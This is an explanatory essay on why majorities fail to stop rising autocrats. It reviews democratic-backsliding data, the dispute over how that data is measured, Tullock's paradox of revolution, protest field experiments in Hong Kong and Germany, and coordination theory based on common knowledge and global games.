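# Why dispersed majorities fail to stop rising autocrats

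## The puzzle and the ideas needed to state it

A rising autocrat is a leader, elected or not, who is removing the limits on his own power but has not yet finished. Courts can still rule against him, newspapers can still criticize him, and legislators, officers and voters, who far outnumber him, together still have the means to stop him. He often succeeds anyway. Political scientists use the term "democratic backsliding" when those who already govern weaken elections, courts, media or legislatures, and much of their research is about why the people who could have stopped it together did not.

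The question is much older than the term. Around 1552 a young Frenchman, Étienne de la Boétie, asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* how so many people, cities and nations could suffer under one tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". He thought arms did not explain it, because more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than escaped danger with their help. He attributed part of this obedience to custom, since people born into subjection take it for the natural state of things. He attributed the rest to profit. Five or six men have access to the tyrant and share in his plunder, six hundred profit under those six, six thousand profit under the six hundred, and so on down until millions have a stake in the tyranny. He proposed that the majority withdraw its consent.

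Nearly two centuries later, in 1741, David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that nothing was more surprising than the ease with which the few govern the many. He reasoned that because "Force is always on the side of the governed", rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead the mamluks, the soldiers who forced those subjects to obey, by what they believed. Hume mostly used "opinion" to mean sincere belief, such as the belief that the government does some general good or that the ruler has a right to rule, and he ranked fear as secondary. A tyrant's own bodily strength doesn't reach far, so he must draw the rest of his power from his subjects' own opinion or from "the presumed opinion of others". A subject may therefore obey a ruler he despises because he expects everyone else to obey, and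 everyone else may be obeying for the same reason.

These two accounts lead to different conclusions about how many people oppose the ruler. If la Boétie's chain of profit reaches far enough down, the opponents may be fewer than they seem. If presumed opinion matters more, they may be a large majority who cannot tell that they are a majority.

### Rising leaders, settled dictators and coups

La Boétie and Hume had in mind rulers who were already firmly in power. Stopping a leader who is still rising is a different task, and so is resisting a coup, in which a small group, usually of soldiers, tries to seize the state within hours or days. Under an established dictator, almost everyone can see what sort of regime they live in, but people who oppose it openly can lose their jobs, their freedom or their lives. During a coup, the breach of law is just as obvious, but there is very little time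 to respond, and a few thousand soldiers and officials may settle the outcome by choosing whom to obey. People facing a rising autocrat have years to act and ordinary legal tools such as votes, lawsuits and strikes, but they often don't agree that anything has happened that calls for using them.

The difference in speed is visible in data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that scores countries on liberal democracy from 0 to 1. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) attribute five of the six steepest one-year falls since 2000 to military coups and the other to a "self-coup" in Tunisia, where the sitting president pushed aside the other branches of government. The next steepest fall was in the United States in 2025, under Donald Trump. A decline as large as the US one took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight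 under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about ten under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey.

Turkey has passed through all three situations. Erdoğan was an elected leader still extending his power when part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016. Turks faced down soldiers in the streets and defeated it. According to *Why Democracies Survive*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Erdoğan used the failed coup to launch a crackdown on the opposition, universities and the media, and within two years he had turned a ceremonial presidency into a powerful one. Nord and colleagues now count Turkey's slide as finished because the country has become a stable autocracy.

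### Terms from the study of collective action

Most explanations of why majorities stay passive use a few terms from economics and from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

A public good is a benefit that everyone gets whether or not they helped to produce it. A dyke, for example, keeps every house behind it dry, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it. Removing a would-be autocrat is likewise a public good for everyone who wants him gone. A free rider enjoys a public good but leaves others to produce it, like a flatmate who uses the clean kitchen but never cleans it.

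In an assurance game, each person wants to act if enough others act, and to hold back otherwise. For example, if two people have a stalled car, each will gladly push if the other does, but neither wants to push alone. Such a game has two stable outcomes, everybody acting and nobody acting, and people can get stuck in the second even though they all prefer the first. A free rider, by contrast, would not act even if he were certain that the others would.

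Actions are strategic substitutes if people become less willing to take part when others do, and strategic complements if they become more willing. Carrying a sofa is an example of the first, because once four friends have turned up to help, a fifth has little reason to come. Dancing at a party is an example of the second, because hardly anyone wants to start but many will join a crowd. Protest can be either, so news of a huge demonstration can keep some of a leader's opponents at home and bring others out.

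A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. All the employees of a firm may have heard privately that it is about to close, but once the director announces it at a staff meeting, each of them also knows that the others know. A population that privately despises its ruler may lack this common knowledge. A focal point is a visible event or rule that lets people expect the same action at the same time without arranging it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, with no phones, will probably both go to the big clock. For opponents of a leader, a stolen election or a broken term limit can be a focal point.

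### The present scale, and the dispute over the scores

Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, lived in the autocracies. V-Dem defines autocracy broadly, so the 92 include 57 countries that hold multiparty elections for the executive that fall short of free and fair. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, is one of these 57. Depending on how borderline cases are classified, there are 84 to 105 autocracies and 74 to 95 democracies.

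V-Dem lists 44 countries as autocratizing, or becoming less democratic, and 18 as becoming more democratic. The number autocratizing peaked at 50 in 2021. A country joins the list when small yearly falls in its score for electoral democracy add up to more than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. The 44 include dictatorships growing harsher as well as democracies in decline, so the figure is not a count of rising autocrats. It also leaves out Russia and Turkey, which are no longer autocratizing because they have already become autocracies.

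Other organisations also report a decline, though a less dramatic one. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) records losses of political rights and civil liberties in 54 countries during 2025 and gains in 35. This was the twentieth consecutive year of overall decline, but the report rates most democracies as resilient. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) finds more countries declining than advancing for the eleventh year in a row, but no change in 81% of its indicators.

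Scores like these depend heavily on judgement. V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts questions such as whether a given election was free and fair, and they answer on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model then combines the answers, giving less weight to experts who diverge from the rest. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng objected that the experts might all be growing more pessimistic together. If the press writes more about backsliding and every expert reads it, scores can fall even though nothing in the countries has changed, and a model that assumes constant standards cannot correct for that.

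So Little and Meng turned to indicators that need little judgement. Governing parties were losing elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who reached a term limit made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. The number of jailed journalists rose, while murders of journalists fell after about 2008. Little and Meng accept that some individual countries have become less democratic, including Hungary and Venezuela.

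Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that election results are a poor measure of backsliding because today's leaders avoid the crude violations that such indicators detect. Even changes to term limits are ambiguous. Rafael Correa removed one in Ecuador so that he could run again, whereas Erdoğan adopted them while centralizing power. They also looked for signs of shared pessimism among the experts, which should lower scores in all countries together. Yet between 2012 and 2022 V-Dem's electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not clearly move in more than 100. Experts may also revise their own earlier scores, but fewer than 1.4% had done so on any of the indicators in question, and their revisions did not tend towards pessimism.

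Little and Meng replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that none of this tests the particular bias they had in mind. They also asked a question that is harder to dismiss: if leaders have gutted rights and courts, why are they not staying in office longer? Perhaps leaders are not making more attempts than before. Or perhaps they are, and voters punish them for it, in which case majorities stop rising autocrats more often than the more pessimistic accounts imply. The political scientist Javier Corrales points out in *The Pushback Era* that Brazil, Poland and Hungary have all voted illiberal leaders out in the 2020s.

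V-Dem researchers later ran an experiment on 334 of their own experts, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). Of these experts, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half were asked about the world before they were asked about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), they rated the trend in democracy at home 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. Oddly, the same change of order did make experts significantly gloomier about trends in their country's restaurants (0.63 compared with 0.71). The democracy result is evidence against a large bias. But one survey question is a weak substitute for years of alarming headlines, and the small difference is in the direction expected from Little and Meng's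 argument.

Which side is right matters little for the puzzle of passive majorities. Both sides accept that leaders have dismantled checks in particular countries, and an explanation of what happened in Hungary does not depend on the world average. The more serious limitation is that these scores measure how far a leader has got in dismantling checks, not how many people opposed him.

### Whether there is a majority at all

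A leader can dismantle the checks on his power while much of the country supports him. Nord and colleagues rate the American elections of 2024 as free and fair, yet the largest one-year decline in American democracy they have ever recorded came under the man who won. La Boétie likewise wrote that once profits large and small have spread down the chain of a tyrant's dependents, almost as many people find tyranny to their advantage as would like to be free.

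A majority can fail to resist only if it wanted to resist. A case therefore counts as an example of the puzzle only if there is evidence that opponents outnumbered supporters, such as a fair vote or a survey that people could answer without fear. Evidence that people disliked what the leader did is not enough, because a voter may disapprove of an attack on the courts and still prefer the leader to the opposition. Better coordination would not change that voter's choice. It also matters which group the majority is in. Members of parliament decide an impeachment, whatever the public thinks, and in a coup the soldiers, Hume's mamluks, matter more than the public or parliament.

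Researchers have proposed six main mechanisms to explain why opponents who have the numbers to stop a rising autocrat, or would find that they do if they counted themselves, fail to use them. They developed these mechanisms for different situations, and an argument that fits one situation may fail in another.

- Each opponent leaves the cost of resistance to others. Economists applied this free-rider argument to revolutions against established governments.
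- People who would gladly act wait to see whether enough others will. Versions of this argument exist for all three situations, and it fits the first hours of a coup especially well.
- Opponents state in public a preference they do not hold in private, which is known as preference falsification, so nobody can see how many they are. The theory drew on established dictatorships, above all the communist ones that fell in 1989.
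- The leader advances by small and mostly legal steps, none of which seems worth a fight. This is an argument about leaders who are still rising.
- Voters who value democracy nevertheless put their party or its policies first. This too concerns rising leaders, and specifically elected ones.
- Legislators, party leaders and officers who have the power to stop him give way, and may even vote their own powers away. The classic cases are the German parliament in 1933 and the French one in 1940.

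## Why each person gains by leaving resistance to others

A majority may want a leader gone, know it is a majority and agree on what he is doing, and still do nothing. The economist Olson (1965) gave a general reason in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Anyone who contributes to a public good bears the whole burden of contributing but receives only a small part of the benefit. The larger the group, the less difference one member makes, so Olson expected large groups to have the most trouble acting on a shared interest.

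Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, a review of fifty years of research, liken a revolt to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if everyone cooperated. (The rival description is the assurance game.)

### Tullock's paradox of revolution

Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, turned Olson's reasoning into a sum that any potential rebel could do. With the symbols slightly changed, it has these parts:

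- G is what a successful revolt is worth to this one person as a public good, for example the value to her of living under a better government.
- p is the chance that the revolt succeeds without her.
- d is the amount by which her joining raises that chance.
- R is her private reward for having taken part if the revolt succeeds, such as a post in the new government.
- P is her private penalty if it fails, such as prison.
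- w is the chance that she gets hurt in the fighting, and J is the harm if she does.
- T is the entertainment value of taking part.

If she stays at home, she can expect p × G. If she joins, she can expect

(p + d) × G + (p + d) × R − (1 − p − d) × P − w × J + T.

The amount p × G appears in both and cancels out, because she gets the better government either way. The public good therefore affects her choice only through d × G. In a large country d is so small that Tullock dropped it from his approximate version, which leaves only private terms: reward, penalty, injury and entertainment. He did a similar calculation for people who fight on the government's side, with rewards if it survives and penalties if it falls. On this view, people choose a side based on how each side can reward or harm them.

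Suppose a country has ten million adults, removing its leader is worth $100,000 to each of them, and each participant raises the chance of success by one in ten million. Joining then raises a person's own expected benefit by one cent. If joining also carries a 1% risk of an arrest or beating that she would pay $50,000 to avoid, its expected cost is $500. Everyone else faces the same tradeoff, so all ten million stay home and forgo a combined benefit of $1 trillion.

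Tullock called this a paradox because the argument implies that mass revolutions do not happen, but some have. Courtois and colleagues describe the reasoning as correct despite this contradiction, and they find none of the solutions proposed since 1971 entirely satisfactory.

### Whether concern for others changes the sum

The one cent counts only the participant's own gain. Tullock thought that counting other people's gains would change little. In *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, Tännsjö (2007) quotes him as writing that the common good "drops out of the equations", and describes two philosophers with similar views. Gregory Kavka imagined a population of perfect utilitarians, who weigh everyone's welfare equally. He argued that one person is so unlikely to decide the outcome that even a huge benefit to all, multiplied by that chance, will probably be smaller than what that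 person would lose by taking part. Allen Buchanan also treated the chance of one person tipping the balance as negligible.

Tännsjö replied that this is a mistake in arithmetic. A person who cares about everyone has to multiply the small chance by everyone's gain. In the example, one ten-millionth of $1 trillion is $100,000, which is 200 times the cost of joining. She breaks even if she gives each stranger only half a percent of the weight she gives herself, because she then values their combined expected gain at $500.

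The same calculation works for a country of any size. Let N be the number of people, a the weight she puts on each of the others, and C her expected cost. She should join if

d × G × (1 + a × (N − 1)) > C.

If d is 1/N, the size of the country practically cancels out, and the condition becomes a × G > C. This is because each person in a larger population is less likely to make the difference, but more people benefit if she does. For someone completely impartial, a is 1, so joining makes sense whenever it costs her less than the average citizen would gain from success. Kavka's conclusion can still be right under a regime that kills its opponents. If joining carries a one-in-ten risk of death, and she values her life at $5 million, her expected cost is $500,000, five times what the average citizen would gain.

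A great deal depends on the assumed effect of one person. The table keeps the cost at $500 and changes only that effect.

| One participant raises the chance of success by | Her own gain | Everyone's gain | Weight on strangers needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 cent | $100,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 cent | $10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 cent | $1,000 | 50% |
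| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 cent | $100 | 500% |

In the last row, even someone who cares about strangers as much as about herself stays at home.

Which row is realistic depends on what she believes about the others. Suppose the revolt needs one million of the ten million, so she is decisive only if exactly 999,999 others join. If she knew that each of them had an independent 10% chance of joining, her chance of being decisive would be about one in 2,400. With a 9% chance of each joining, hers would be a decimal with more than 2,500 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

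Nobody has such knowledge, and Shadmehr's *Protest Puzzles* (2021) examines what happens without it. In his model, each citizen knows her own cost of protesting but can only guess at other people's. For a citizen who is indifferent between joining and staying home, every level of turnout from nobody to everybody is equally likely. With N other citizens there are N + 1 possible levels, and she is decisive at exactly one of them, so her chance of being decisive is 1/(N + 1), close to the one in ten million in the example. Shadmehr concludes that if citizens give some fixed weight to each other's welfare, some of them will accept a real cost to join, however large the country is.

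A person who feels sure that the revolt will fall far short has almost no chance of being decisive, so concern for others gives her almost no reason to act. Tännsjö accepts that her own estimate of that chance is what matters, but he gives reasons why it might be higher than Tullock supposed. Her small group may be crucial in its region, and the region crucial to the whole country. She may have a skill that few others have. The new government may also be slightly better if more people help to bring it about.

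Tännsjö then draws on research in social psychology to explain when oppressed people act for their group. They must believe that the oppression will not end by itself, that they can end it together, that they have little hope of rising into the ruling group on their own, and that they belong with all of the oppressed, not just some of them. He warns that an efficient oppressor tends to undermine these beliefs. The chain of profit that La Boétie described undermined the third by giving ambitious subjects hope of rising alone.

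Tännsjö's arithmetic is right, and it refutes the claim that the common good drops out of the calculation. But it does not support his stronger statement that revolution will take place if people care about the common good, because people who care may still think the attempt hopeless or too dangerous. There is some evidence that motives beyond private gain matter in practice. In *Protests*, a review of protest movements around the world, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that people's values predict whether they take part, whereas a country's year-to-year economic performance is not strongly correlated with protest.

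### Private rewards, leaders, pleasure and low costs

Olson's solution was the selective incentive, a private reward that goes only to those who take part. In Tullock's calculation, this increases R. Courtois and colleagues cite Samuel Popkin, who applied the idea to the Vietnam War in 1979. Such rewards can explain why a few hundred organizers work full time for a movement. They explain a crowd of a million much less well, because no movement has a million posts to hand out and most such rewards come only if it wins. Somebody must also pay for the rewards beforehand, which is itself a contribution to a public good.

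Tullock thought that the people who overthrow rulers are mostly insiders with a great deal to gain. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) explains his view that a dictator has little to fear from the public and much to fear from high officials, who have both the means to remove him and the prospect of taking his place. On this view, dictators normally fall to coups, and stories of a popular rising are often myth. This fits Hume's remark that the sultan had to lead his mamluks by their opinion. But it doesn't explain why crowds took part in the risings that did happen. Courtois and colleagues note that recent theories about revolutionary leaders also mostly set the free-rider problem aside. Nor can insiders be relied on to stop a leader who is still rising, because those best placed to do so may expect to profit from his success.

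Other researchers emphasize T, the value of the experience itself. Some assume a "warm glow" that people feel only if they took part in a revolution that succeeded. Others assume that expressing anger is satisfying whether or not it achieves anything. Shadmehr objects that neither assumption solves the paradox, because if the experience itself leaves people no worse off for taking part, there was no puzzle to begin with. These accounts also leave the timing unexplained, since people who enjoy expressing their anger could have done so a year earlier.

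Apolte finds a gap in Tullock's theory for cases where taking part requires little effort or risk. Many people may then do small disloyal things, such as complaining openly or going to a legal demonstration, without any plan to overthrow anyone. A ruler can punish them only if he stays in power, so each new sign of disloyalty lowers the punishment the next person can expect. Past a critical point, disloyalty keeps spreading and leads to a revolution that few people had intended. Timur Kuran built his theory of sudden revolutions on this kind of process, whereas Tullock thought such expressive motives played little part. Apolte's model does not determine what first brings disloyalty to the critical point. A trivial grievance can be enough, while years of severe deprivation may not be, so he agrees with Tullock that a population's misery is a poor guide to whether it will revolt.

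Most opponents of a rising autocrat can resist with little sacrifice, since they can still vote, sue and march legally. Suppose an evening's demonstration costs someone the equivalent of $20. If her presence has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the outcome, going is worthwhile even if she gives strangers only 0.02% of the weight she gives herself. Attending one demonstration will usually change the odds by less than joining a revolt would. Even so, danger is a weaker excuse for her than for someone living under a settled dictatorship. If she stays at home, it is more likely because she thinks her presence will change nothing or that enough people will go without her.

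### The Hong Kong experiments

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether people stay away from a protest when they expect others to come. Their paper, *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied the democracy march that took place in Hong Kong every 1 July. Half a million people had marched in 2003 and forced the government to withdraw a national security bill. Police had sometimes used tear gas and batons against protesters, but the marches were legal.

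A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one Hong Kong university whether they planned to go. The students also guessed what percentage of the others in the study planned to go and what percentage would actually go. The researchers paid them HK$10 (a little over one US dollar) for each guess within two percentage points. About 17% planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure and reminded them of their own earlier guess. Everyone could guess actual attendance again. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked who had gone. The results cover the 1,234 students who answered all three surveys.

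Students who had guessed too low raised their estimate of actual attendance by about 4.5 points more than similar students who had not received the news, and students who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points more. The news had the opposite effect on their own attendance, reducing it by 2.1 percentage points, from 3.5% to 1.4%, among those who had guessed too low and increasing it by 6.4 points, from 0.9% to 7.3%, among those who had guessed too high. Overall, marching was a strategic substitute for these students, since a rise of one point in the share of other students they expected to march made them about half a point less likely to march themselves.

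These percentages are based on few people, since only 37 of the students (3%) marched. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who received the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not receive it. Among those who had guessed too low, 8 of the 585 who received the figure marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who did not receive it, and that difference is only marginally significant.

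Attendance was also self-reported, but there is reason to trust the answers. Students expressed no more hostility to the Chinese Communist Party when a survey method hid their individual replies than when they were asked directly. The usual biases would also have worked against the result, because students who heard that many others planned to march would have been more likely to march themselves if they wanted to please the researchers or took the high number as a sign of a good cause.

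Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result, and only the first is free riding in Olson's sense. If a march needs a certain number of people to impress the government, those who expect enough people to come may leave the marching to others. Consistent with this, students who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march, even compared with students of similar political views and expectations. The second reason is fear, since students believed that a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. The third is reputation. Joining a small march is stronger proof of conviction than joining a huge one, so students who want to impress their friends have less reason to join a big march. The students who came out after learning that fewer people would march had especially anti-authoritarian friends.

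*Choosing The Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (Canen and Chakraborty, 2022) raises a subtler problem with the payment for guesses. Someone paid only for landing within two points should name the figure she thinks likeliest. But her decision to march should depend on her average expectation, which also takes account of less likely figures. A student might think 14% the likeliest turnout but see some chance of a far larger one, so that her average is 27%. When she hears that the figure is 17%, her likeliest figure goes up but her average goes down. If she then stays at home, it may be because she now expects fewer people, which would make marching a strategic complement. Canen and Chakraborty estimate that more than a third of the students could have changed their average in the opposite direction from their stated guess.

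They do not claim that this happened, and the original reading holds if students' beliefs were roughly symmetrical around the figure they thought most likely. The objection also seems to apply mainly to students who had guessed too low. Those who had guessed too high put planned participation at about 36% on average. For nearly any plausible spread of beliefs around such a guess, learning that the figure was 17% would lower both the turnout a student thought most likely and the average turnout the student expected. That group also showed the larger and clearer effect. So the evidence for substitutes holds up, though it depends heavily on those 18 marchers.

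Shadmehr suggests why Hong Kong might differ from a revolution. A person is most likely to be decisive when she expects turnout to be close to what the protest needs. News of more participants therefore makes her more useful if she expected too few people, but less useful if she already expected enough. The 2016 march had modest aims, such as denouncing an unpopular chief executive and rallying voters before an election, so students could easily think that enough people would come without them. Toppling a regime takes far more people, so each additional participant should encourage others to join.

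A regime that a few people could bring down may sometimes be safer than a stronger one, because everyone leaves the job to somebody else. Shadmehr derived this result only for some values of his model's parameters, and the Hong Kong experiment did not test it. If it is right, opponents of a rising autocrat are most tempted to free ride early on, when a fairly small effort would still stop him.

Some of the same researchers then studied what brings people back to a movement. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) gave randomly chosen students at the same university an indirect financial incentive to attend the 2017 march. They also varied the share of students in the same subject and year who got the incentive, from none to three-quarters. The incentive raised attendance by 10 percentage points. A year later, when nobody had an incentive, the students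 who had received one in 2017 were still 5 points more likely to march than the others.

The students' political views had hardly changed. The effect lasted only for students in subject and year groups where at least half had also received the incentive, and these students reported more new political friendships. Bursztyn and colleagues think friends and strangers affect people differently. A large crowd of strangers can make one more marcher seem unnecessary, whereas going with friends makes a march more enjoyable and easier to arrange, and friends may notice who stays away. Organizers who recruit whole classes or workplaces may therefore lose fewer people to free riding than those who only announce a large turnout.

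### When a large turnout attracts people

Studies outside Hong Kong have also found that people do less when they expect others to do more. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, recruited 1,510 potential climate protesters in Germany's four largest cities and gave a random subset information that changed how many others they expected to attend. Each percentage-point increase in the share of other subjects a person expected to attend lowered her own chance of attending by 0.67 percentage points. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) worked with a major European party during a national election and told randomly chosen canvassers how many of their fellow canvassers intended to go out. Those who were told a higher number than they had expected planned less canvassing and did less.

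Neither team paid people for accurate guesses, partly because they worried that a party's supporters would find payment odd or that it would put honest answers in doubt. Canen and Chakraborty point out that without payment it is unclear whether people state their average expectation, the figure they think most likely or something else. The researchers chose at random who received the information, so the fall in actual canvassing does not depend on how the guesses are interpreted.

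A further experiment found both effects around the same protests. *Group size and protest mobilization across movements and countermovements*, by the same team as the canvassing study, recruited likely protesters before two marches by the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a German right-wing party, in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, along with people likely to join the left-wing counterprotests. Each person saw either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout. On the right, a high forecast for their own side made people less willing to march, by 0.15 standard deviations. On the left, it made them more willing, by 0.17 standard deviations, and photographs participants sent from the Berlin protest supported this. Both effects are fairly small. Forecasts of the opposing side's turnout made no detectable difference to either group.

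The researchers attribute the contrast to the social side of protesting. The left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement, more often enjoyed its protests, which resembled street parties, and could expect most of society to approve. A bigger crowd increased all of these benefits. AfD supporters could expect scorn, and more of it if the march was bigger. The researchers did not assign these differences at random, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It fits the Hong Kong finding that friends keep people coming back to protests.

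Earlier research outside the laboratory also suggested that protest decisions are complements, meaning that people are more likely to join when they expect others to. Cantoni and colleagues cite studies in which Chilean students joined protests because fellow students did, an online social network raised protest turnout in Russia, and mobile phones raised it in Africa. But fellow students, social networks and phones also spread news of a protest's time, place and cause, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of expecting a large crowd.

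Participants in the field experiments had no realistic chance of removing a leader that day. Climate marches and annual demonstrations recur, so people who miss one can hope to make up for it at the next. Cantoni and colleagues themselves expect people to be more willing to join when they believe others will in a single confrontation that will either topple a ruler or end in defeat, and where even a small protest is certain to be repressed, since a larger crowd then spreads the danger over more people.

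A survey experiment in Hungary in August 2024, when Orbán was still in power, comes closer to the situation of people facing a leader who has weakened democracy. *The Effect of Politicization on Protest Participation in Non-Democracies (2025)* reports that respondents became less inclined to protest when researchers described the issue as more prominent and more divisive, with more groups involved. This was mainly because they thought protest would achieve less and expected less public support. A survey cannot show who would have turned up. Still, these Hungarians held back because they expected too few others to take part, unlike free riders, who stay home because they expect enough people to protest without them.

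## Why willing people wait for one another

Like the Hungarians in that survey, many people would gladly join a protest or revolt that was going to succeed, but each doubts that enough others will come. They are in an assurance game, which would become a free-rider problem if a single payoff changed.

### A revolt that needs forty people

Suppose a town has 100 adults who all want the ruler gone, and a revolt succeeds if at least 40 join. Someone who joins gets 5 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails. A bystander gets 3 if it succeeds, since she is rid of the ruler too, and 0 if it fails. The extra 2 for joiners might come from pride, the respect of friends or a say in what comes next.

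Let q be one person's estimate of the chance of success, and ignore the small chance that she tips the outcome herself. Joining is then worth 5q − 10(1 − q), and staying at home is worth 3q. She should join if

15q − 10 > 3q, which means q > 10/12, or about 83%.

This town has two stable outcomes. If everyone expects everyone else to join, success is certain, and each person joins because 5 is better than 3. If everyone expects nobody else to join, each person stays home and gets 0, because a lone rebel would lose 10. Everyone is better off in the first outcome, and the two differ only in what people expect of each other, not in what they want. A fairly small difference in expectations can be enough. If a townsperson thinks each of the other 99 has an independent 50% chance of joining, there is about a 98% chance that at least 40 of them will, and she should join. If she thinks each has a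 40% chance, success is only about 50% likely and she should stay home.

If the bystander also gets 5 on success, staying at home is worth 5q, and joining would be better only if q were greater than 1, which is impossible. Even someone certain of victory gains nothing by joining, and anyone less certain risks losing 10, so the bystander becomes a free rider. The table shows the cases in between.

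| Bystander's payoff on success | Joiner's advantage on success | Chance of success needed to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 1 | 91% |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 0 | joining never pays |

The middle column corresponds to the private reward in Tullock's calculation. As long as that reward is above zero, people can be persuaded to turn out by convincing them that others will. This doesn't work on people in the last row, and the Hong Kong students who stayed away when they expected more marchers behaved more like them.

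### Why it is not enough that everyone knows

Suppose someone slips a leaflet under all 100 doors one night, with proof that the whole town wants the ruler gone. By morning everyone knows it, but no reader can tell how many neighbours got a copy. A reader who guesses that each neighbour had a 30% chance of getting one should put the chance that at least 40 others have read it at about 2%. Even a reader who is sure that everyone got the leaflet must wonder whether the others are sure, because those who aren't will stay at home. Reading the leaflet aloud in a crowded square removes both doubts, because all the listeners can see each other listening.

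The game theorist Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), used this idea to explain public ceremonies. If each person wants to take part only if others do, people need to know what the others know as well as the facts themselves. A ceremony can provide that knowledge even if its content is already familiar. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, an article about Chwe's work, gives the example of a presidential inauguration. Viewers already know who won the election, but they learn that everyone else is watching too. Chwe applied the argument to insurgent movements as well as existing authorities, so a ruler's parade and an opposition rally can work the same way. Organizers of festivals during the French Revolution favoured circular layouts, which let spectators see one another.

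*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* reports an experimental test. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a possibly higher one, which they would get only if the partner also chose to work together. Some pairs heard the payoffs together over a loudspeaker. In other pairs, a messenger told both people, or each person found out separately. More people tried to cooperate after the loudspeaker announcement than in either of the other cases. Participants risked far less than prison, but the result supports Chwe's claim that people treat a public announcement differently from a fact that each of them happens to know.

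In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly distinguishes blunt statements, which create common knowledge, from polite euphemisms, which do not. This suggests a drawback of the jokes and coded phrases that people use under repressive governments. The ambiguity of a hint protects the speaker by letting her deny what she meant, but it also leaves her listeners unsure whether everyone understood.

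Perfect common knowledge requires an endless chain of reasoning that nobody works through. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) points out that real groups never reach this ideal and rely on rules of thumb, such as gathering face to face and having each member declare that he is willing. Even perfect common knowledge would not be enough to start the revolt in the town. After the reading in the square, everyone could still go home because they expected everyone else to. The townspeople also need a reason to expect action at a particular time and place.

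Soldiers in a coup face the same problem, but have only a few hours to resolve it. An officer who would accept either side mainly wants to avoid being on the losing one, so he watches what other officers do. Whoever controls the main broadcaster can tell all of them at once that one side has won, and that side may then win because they believe it.

### How private doubts can settle the outcome

The town's payoffs alone do not determine which of its two stable outcomes occurs. A global game, in which each player has slightly different information about the situation, can give a definite prediction. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) traces the idea to Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who showed in 1993 that small errors in what each of two players knows can leave only one outcome. Economists have since applied the method to bank runs, currency crises and revolts.

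In the version for revolts, θ is the share of the population needed to bring down the ruler. Nobody knows θ exactly, but everyone has a private signal close to the truth, such as gossip from a cousin in the police. Someone whose signal leads her to expect that the ruler is about to fall by himself will join whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly less encouraging signal can infer that such people probably exist and will join, so it may be safe for her to join too. The next person can count on both of them, and so on along the scale.

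The same reasoning also works from the other end, starting with people whose signals suggest that the ruler would survive even if everyone revolted. They stay at home, so people whose signals make the ruler look slightly weaker expect fewer others to join, and they stay at home too. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and people join only if their signals make the ruler look weaker than that.

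A person exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether most people's signals are more or less encouraging than hers. For her, every level of turnout from nobody to everybody is equally likely, as it was for the undecided citizen in Shadmehr's model. She therefore puts the chance that turnout reaches θ at 1 − θ. If r is the joiner's advantage on success and L is the loss on failure, the ruler falls only if

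θ < r / (r + L).

This holds when private signals are accurate relative to public information. In the town, the joiner's advantage r is 2 and the loss on failure L is 10, so the ruler falls only if removing him takes fewer than about 17 people out of 100. It takes 40, so the town stays quiet, even though almost everyone has good information that 40 would be enough and all of them would be better off if they acted. The revolt would take place only if the loss on failure dropped from 10 to below 3, or the joiner's advantage rose from 2 to above 6.7.

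Public information can undo this result. Morris and Shin list objections to their own approach, including that the single outcome depends on how precise private signals are compared with public ones. If everyone can watch the same thing, such as a market price, they can use it to coordinate, and several outcomes become possible again. So a public event gives the town residents' revolt a chance that private information did not. It is also hard to identify the "signals" in real life, which makes it hard to check whether the conditions hold. The figure of 17 is therefore better taken as an illustration of how much damage private doubt can do than as a forecast.

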